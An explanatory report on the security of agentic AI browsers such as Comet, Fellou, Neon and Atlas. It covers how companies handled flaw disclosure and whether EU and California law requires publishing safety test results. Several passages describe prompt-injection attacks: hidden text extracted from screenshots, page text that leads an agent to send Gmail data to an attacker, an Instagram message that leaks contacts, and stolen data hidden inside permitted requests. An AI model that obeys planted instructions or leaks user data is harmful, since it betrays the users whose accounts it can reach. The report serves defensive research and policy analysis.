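Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib put instructions on a page in faint blue text on a yellow background, where a person would hardly notice them. When the user took a screenshot and asked a question, Comet extracted the text and its assistant followed the instructions. The researchers suspected that Comet used text-recognition software, but could not confirm this because Comet's code is not public.

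The other attack was on Fellou, a smaller agentic browser. Fellou was somewhat resistant to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. It sent a page's content to its model whenever the user asked it to go to that page, so the user did not have to ask for a summary. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration in which the agent then opened Gmail and passed private information to the attacker. Chaikin and Sahib did not say how many times they tried either attack.

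In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a broader study of weak isolation in several agentic browsers. Its engineers identified four ways for data to cross a boundary that should have stopped it:

- Text from an untrusted page or file enters the agent's conversation.
- Private data from the user's accounts enters the conversation.
- The agent uses something from the conversation to change the user's browser or accounts.
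- Information from the conversation leaves in a request to an outside site.

An attacker who can only add text to the conversation can make the agent give false answers. If the agent can also send requests, the attacker can steal what is in the conversation, and if it can read the user's accounts, the attacker can steal from those too. The engineers demonstrated all three attacks. In one case, a direct message on Instagram led the agent to leak the names of the user's contacts. In another, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then have entered private information. Restricting the agent to approved sites did not always help, because the engineers could hide stolen data in requests that looked permissible.

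They proposed that once the conversation contains material from one site, the agent may send requests only to that site, and once it contains material from two, it may send none. This would stop most of these thefts, but it would also prevent the T-shirt purchase described earlier, which needs both the user's inbox and the shop. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* proposes a milder rule, under which the browser tracks where data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on another site. In the paper's tests on an open-source browser, this rule stopped every attack and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, but it relies on the user to read the question properly.

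Trail of Bits did not name the browsers because their makers declined to take part in coordinated disclosure. Developers can still learn a lot from the study, but users cannot tell whether their browser had these flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

### Reporting flaws to the companies

Researchers who report a problem to the company, often through a bug bounty, can get an answer from people who can see the code, which testing alone cannot provide. But the company decides what counts as a flaw, and it may not answer at all. Terms of use can also restrict researchers, for example by forbidding automated use, and a bounty usually permits testing only within a defined scope.

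Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw in Fellou to its maker on 20 August and the screenshot flaw to Perplexity on 1 October. Their timeline lists no reply or fix from either company, and Willison could not tell from their post whether the flaws still existed. The day after they published the post, Perplexity called prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry", according to PPC Land.

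In late August, the security company LayerX told Perplexity that a malicious link could make Comet's assistant leak email and calendar data. Perplexity reportedly replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable". That response is weak evidence that the flaw was harmless, because Opera closed Brave's report on Neon with the same label and fixed the flaw days later, and Perplexity raised its rating of the flaw that ActiveFence found.

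Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Google, Microsoft and Brave replied constructively, while Anthropic and Mozilla's Firefox team did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the researchers finished their paper, though the University of Washington later wrote that the company had declined the report. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers did not have a complete attack that started with a prompt injection. A company that receives many speculative reports has good reason to ask for a working attack, but this rule excludes evidence about the browser's design, which determines how much damage the next successful injection can do.

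### Who does the research, and why

Brave was building a competing product, and its series of posts was also good advertising for it. Chaikin and Sahib were open about the competition. They began their first Comet post with Brave's plan for its assistant, Leo, to browse and book flights for the user, and ended the October post by promising to explain how Brave would bring agentic browsing to its 100 million users more securely.

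Willison responded to the first post with the proverb about people in glass houses, meaning that Leo would face the same unsolved problem of separating the user's instructions from the page's content.

Sahib also has a personal stake in the work's reputation. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, on his website, he writes that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas, but he doesn't say which. Logged-out mode resembles Brave's advice to isolate agentic browsing, but Watch Mode was part of ChatGPT agent a month before Brave's first post.

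LayerX and ActiveFence sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about browsers. Trail of Bits sells audits, and Perplexity was a client. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's research received gifts from Microsoft, and they list Edge among the browsers with stronger security. But they also reported that Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from different sites, a result unfavorable to Microsoft.

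A demonstration that others can repeat removes most of the doubt about whether a flaw is real. Roesner and Kohlbrenner published their prompts and test pages, so anyone with two web domains can rerun the tests. If the result is the same, the study's funding doesn't matter. But a company can change its servers, after which nobody can repeat an attack on the old version. In that case the best confirmation is an admission by the company, because it has an interest in denying the flaw. Opera reproduced Brave's attack on Neon, and Perplexity's head of communications said the company had worked with Brave to fix the first Comet flaw.

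Someone who repeats a demonstration still cannot tell how the researchers chose their targets or how many failed attempts they left out. Brave's posts cover Comet, Fellou and Neon, so they are not evidence that Brave's own assistant, Leo, is safer. A fair comparison needs the same test on every product, preferably run by someone who sells none of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study comes closest to this. Leo did well in it, but largely because it could not yet act on web pages.

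A security firm's motives matter much more when nobody can check its claims. PPC Land reports that security firms found Comet "up to 85% more vulnerable" to phishing and web attacks than traditional browsers, but it does not describe the tests. That figure therefore deserves much less trust than a working attack from the same firms.

### What remained largely unmeasured

Most outside tests of commercial browsers looked for data theft through planted instructions. Researchers have begun to study other failures, but mainly on simulated websites or with open-source agents.

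*AgentTell* (2026) tested agents with no attacker present. In one task, the agent had seen on another website that the user belonged to a trade union, and the user had asked it to keep such facts private. It then had to register the user for an event, either through the union or without naming an organisation. Agents that had read the affiliation chose the union option in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the user's membership. No outside study appears to report how often Comet, Neon or Atlas made other ordinary mistakes, such as booking the wrong date or ordering the wrong item.

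Recent research has given more attention to unwanted purchases and messages. *ANGLER* (2026) covers 8,316 cases in nine test environments. After each case, software checks whether the agent sent an unauthorised message, changed an account setting or completed a transaction. This check is more reliable than the agent's own account.

Manipulative design, such as a misleading button, can also cause a purchase to go wrong. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) examines how agents respond to such tricks in common tasks like adding an item to a cart. It cites a 2024 review in which consumer protection agencies found at least one possible trick on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined. Users of a released browser still have no figure for how often it buys something they did not want.

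Evidence on harmful requests from users is also limited. *Harness Matters* included some, but did not cover Comet, Neon or Dia.

Outsiders have not published a count of how often browsers ask for confirmation when they should. Roesner and Kohlbrenner mention that confirmation requests often stopped their simple attacks, but give no number. A researcher could measure this fairly easily by having each browser make 100 purchases from a test shop. But the count would not be enough, because the user also needs an accurate description of the action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) explains that an agent may take the name of a button from parts of the page's code that an attacker controls. The user could then approve a harmless-sounding action while the agent does something else.

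Real incidents are the hardest to count. Planted instructions exist outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies their prevalence, techniques and aims, and *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports of them by Google and by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. But researchers who find an instruction on a page cannot tell from it whether any agent obeyed it, and a victim might never notice the attack.

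An agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Meta's agent, Muse, gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. A journalist can document a case like this, but only the companies have the records that could show how many there have been.

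## Should publication be required?

Outsiders can attack a browser a few hundred times, but only its maker has the records of private audits, internal test scores and failures among real users. The case for a law that makes companies publish some of this evidence has four premises:

1. People need evidence about the whole product to judge its risk.
2. Makers have this evidence or can produce it.
3. Makers do not publish enough of it unprompted.
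4. Publication helps defenders more than attackers.

Even if all four are true, a legal duty to publish could still be a mistake, because it might cost too much, mislead people or displace something more useful.

### Testing the premises

A system card can help people who never open it, because employers' security teams, journalists and reviewers would read it and pass on what matters. Reviewers of Dia and Neon have so far had to work mostly from help pages and blog posts. Hardly any shopper would read a card, and one who did might not know how to interpret an attack success rate of 0.5%.

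These readers could consult the model's card, but the need for product-level evidence seems well established. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models because almost every agent depends on one of them, but they also warn regulators and buyers about "false assurance from model-only documentation". Staufer told the University of Cambridge that behaviours critical to safety emerge from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model. *Harness Matters* reports large differences between harnesses, which supports his point.

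Producing that evidence is harder because the browser maker and its model supplier each control part of the system, and results go out of date when the model changes or attackers improve. But a company can date its results, and it can test attacks on its own finished browser without knowing how the model works. Academic researchers ran 150 attacks on Atlas by hand, and Perplexity commissioned an audit of Comet before launch.

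Some companies already publish voluntarily. Anthropic has released attack success rates for its browser extension since August 2025, and Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties or disclosure programmes for 18 of the 30 agents they studied. In theory, competition could force other makers to publish too, because customers should start to treat missing results as a bad sign once makers with good results publish theirs. This only works if customers notice that results are missing. More than a year after Anthropic's first figures, Google and Microsoft had published no comparable rates for their own browser agents.

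Staufer and colleagues conclude from their count that "voluntary reporting is insufficient and structured requirements may be needed". They do not specify the requirements, and they mention large-scale, coordinated industry efforts as another possible remedy. Their data support the claim about voluntary reporting better than the claim about requirements. They measured how little companies published but did not compare companies that were required to report with companies that were not, and a requirement might increase the number of documents without improving their quality.

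No browser maker appears to have responded publicly to the policy conclusion of Staufer and colleagues, who kept their correspondence with companies confidential. Companies have taken different positions on related questions of disclosure. OpenAI withheld details of prompt injection from its July 2025 card to avoid helping attackers, while Perplexity's researchers criticised large developers for keeping their benchmarks private.

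OpenAI's concern is relevant to the last premise. A published failure rate could show attackers which browser to target, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement. They reply that they repeated only public information, but that defence would not cover a legal duty to publish, which would reveal new information. The danger is also greater than with ordinary software flaws, because a company cannot simply patch prompt injection and then publish the details.

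But attackers can learn the same thing by practising on their own copy of the browser, and a company can describe its tests without giving the wording of any attack. Staufer warned that without disclosure, vulnerabilities "may only come to light when they are exploited". The premise therefore holds for success rates and general descriptions of tests, but it is much more doubtful for working attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed.

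### Bounties, false assurance and small companies

A safety document written at launch can soon become outdated when the product changes every few weeks. OpenAI gave Atlas a newly trained model two months after launch, which a system card from October 2025 would not have covered. A bug bounty encourages people to look for flaws all year. Users can learn from an ongoing security bulletin when to update, so a bulletin is often more useful than a system card to someone who already has the browser.

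A list of fixed flaws is of limited use to someone choosing a browser. A long list may mean that the company is careless or that it searches unusually hard for flaws, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the current version performs. Requiring companies to repeat the main tests after each major change would solve this, but it would cost more than publishing a single safety document.

Willison wrote in August 2025 that he strongly expected that the concept of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed" and that one could not be built safely. If he is right, a card reporting a low attack success rate could reassure people about a product they should avoid.

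But outsiders can hardly test Willison's view without published attack success rates. If adaptive attackers kept succeeding at high rates year after year, that would support his view. Anthropic's falling figures are some evidence against it. Whether a card misleads depends largely on what the company has to include, such as the number of attempts and the remaining risk.

The most practical objection comes from small companies: a demanding rule could burden a new browser maker while changing little at Google. A large laboratory can spread the cost of professional red-teamers over many products, and Staufer and colleagues found that large AI companies already report most thoroughly. But a small company's browser can read a user's inbox just as a large company's can, and its users face at least as much risk.

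Most of the cost comes from testing, so lawmakers could limit the burden by requiring disclosure but not testing. Each maker would answer the six questions about its browser, and "we did not test this" would be a permitted answer. This would take a small company perhaps a few days. It would also replace many of the Index's "None found" labels with either a result or a confirmed "None". A company could still comply without testing anything, but customers would at least know it hadn't tested.

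### The laws in force in December 2026

The main laws that could require such disclosure are the EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act (2024), California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and general consumer protection law. None requires a browser maker to publish safety test results.

| Rules | Who must comply | What users or the public receive | What goes only to authorities or other companies | Do they cover a browser maker that licenses its model? |
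|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model duties | Companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market | A summary of the training content | Evaluation results, on request, and documentation for companies that build on the model | Not normally |
| AI Act, transparency duties | Providers of AI systems, including agents | Notice that they are dealing with AI, and machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Answers to regulators' requests | Yes |
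| Cyber Resilience Act, since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | Notice of exploited flaws and severe incidents, for affected users | Reports on the same events, the first within 24 hours | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from 11 December 2027 | The same makers | Details of fixed flaws, and warnings about foreseeable risks | A risk assessment and other technical documentation | Yes |
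| SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical incidents | No |
| Consumer protection law | Companies that sell to consumers | Claims that do not mislead | Evidence in an investigation | Yes |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the AI Act regulates both the model and the system around it. The model's developer must document its tests and their results, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, but only authorities can request this documentation. The developer must also tell browser makers enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to meet their own duties, but browser makers have no duty to pass this information on to users.

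Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce the model duties with fines from 2 August 2026. A browser maker takes on these duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, which few small companies could afford. They are more likely to take on the duties inadvertently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company that builds a model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's legal provider if the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU.

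As providers of AI systems, browser makers also have their own duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, under the rules in the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. This duty does not cover communication between machines, so a shop whose server receives an agent's order would probably get no notice. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office steps in mainly when one company provides both the model and the system, so it could oversee OpenAI's browser tools but not normally a small browser built on a licensed model.

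Stricter rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. An ordinary shopping browser is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants would. The European Commission has no separate category for agents and, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, describes its thinking about them as "only preliminary".

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering agentic browsers as products. It lists browsers as "important" products, and the European Commission's *Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) clarifies that the category includes "browsers with AI agent integration". A free browser can also be covered if its maker earns money from it in other ways.

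The boundaries of the browser category are uncertain. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that a product is classified by a single core functionality. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) gives the example of a news app, which does not count as a browser just because it contains one. The ChatGPT desktop app that replaced Atlas might therefore fall outside the category. The classification of extensions such as Claude in Chrome is also unclear, since the Commission mentions extensions under password managers but not under browsers. If both fall outside the category, they would still come under the general rules for software, but their makers could certify them without an outside check.

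Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. They must also inform affected users. These duties also apply to browsers already on the market.

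The attacks that Brave's researchers demonstrated on Comet and Neon would probably not have triggered a report, because there was no known criminal use. Makers may also never hear about real attacks. If an agent orders the wrong item with no attacker involved, that is neither a vulnerability nor a security incident.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to test their products regularly and disclose fixed flaws, including their severity and impact. They may delay publishing the details until users can install the fix. They must also tell users about foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks, which should include prompt injection. The full risk assessment can stay in the technical documentation, which regulators can demand but users cannot. ETSI, a European standards body, has put a draft security standard for browsers out for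 public enquiry and vote.

From the same date, products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, to the extent that the maker's risk assessment shows this requirement applies. It is unclear how this covers prompt injection, which every maker knows about and none has fully solved. If regulators count general susceptibility to it as a vulnerability, hardly any agentic browser could comply. If they count only specific attacks, a maker could fix those and leave the underlying weakness in place, as Perplexity most likely did before Comet's launch. Browsers that pass will carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, and the mark could give more false assurance than any system card.

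California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the law's compute threshold, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A new browser built on an existing model does not trigger a report, even if the same company made both. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

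GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks by trusting companies to disclose it and giving government the power to check. The same reasoning would support requiring browser makers to disclose evidence of risks, but the law's threshold depends on the model's training. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The wording in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* directs it to keep the law focused on frontier models, so the review is unlikely to bring in small browser makers.

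California may go further in other ways. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The state released next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two other new laws create a voluntary system of accredited auditors and, from 2029, a register of AI auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws for frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

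**Consumer protection law.** The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims and omissions. Both apply regardless of who made the model. A company that advertised its agent as safe while it knew of a working attack could face action under either law. But these laws mostly govern what companies tell customers, and cautious wording such as "will generally pause" gives a regulator little to challenge. The EU's general product safety rules also cover some risks outside the Cyber Resilience Act, but they concern health and safety, so they would rarely help someone whose agent made the wrong purchase.

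### A small company launching today

Suppose a company with 20 employees launches an agentic browser in the EU and California in December 2026. It licenses a model from a large laboratory, makes no changes to it, and charges $10 a month.

The company must first check that the model's licence permits use in the EU. If it does, the laboratory remains responsible for the AI Act's model duties and must supply documentation about the model. The company must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. It must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way, unless an exemption applies, such as the one for assistance with standard editing. The temporary relief from marking covered only systems on the market before August 2026, so a new browser cannot use it.

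The company also needs a way to detect and report exploited flaws, because the 24-hour deadline already applies to it. National response teams must offer small companies a helpdesk for this. SB 53 does not apply to the company because it has not trained a frontier model. Consumer law requires its advertising to be truthful.

It can meet all these duties without testing for prompt injection. If it does run tests and half the attacks succeed, it can generally keep that result private as long as it doesn't mislead customers about the risk. It could therefore legally publish a launch post much like those of 2025.

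After 11 December 2027, a browser already on the market will come under the full Cyber Resilience Act only once its maker substantially modifies it, but frequent new features could make that happen quickly. The company would then have to explain the browser's main functions and security properties, warn about foreseeable risks and disclose the flaws it fixes. That would at least partly answer three of the six questions for users: what the agent can do, which flaws the company fixed and what risk remains. The company would still not have to publish what it tested or the results.

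The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may not cover the licensed model. Makers must take care that third-party components do not compromise their products, but the Act excludes cloud services that someone else designed and developed outside the maker's responsibility. A model that runs on the laboratory's servers could be excluded for this reason. The browser company would still have to assess the risks of connecting its product to the model, but the laboratory might have no duties under the Act for the model, even though it decides what the agent does.
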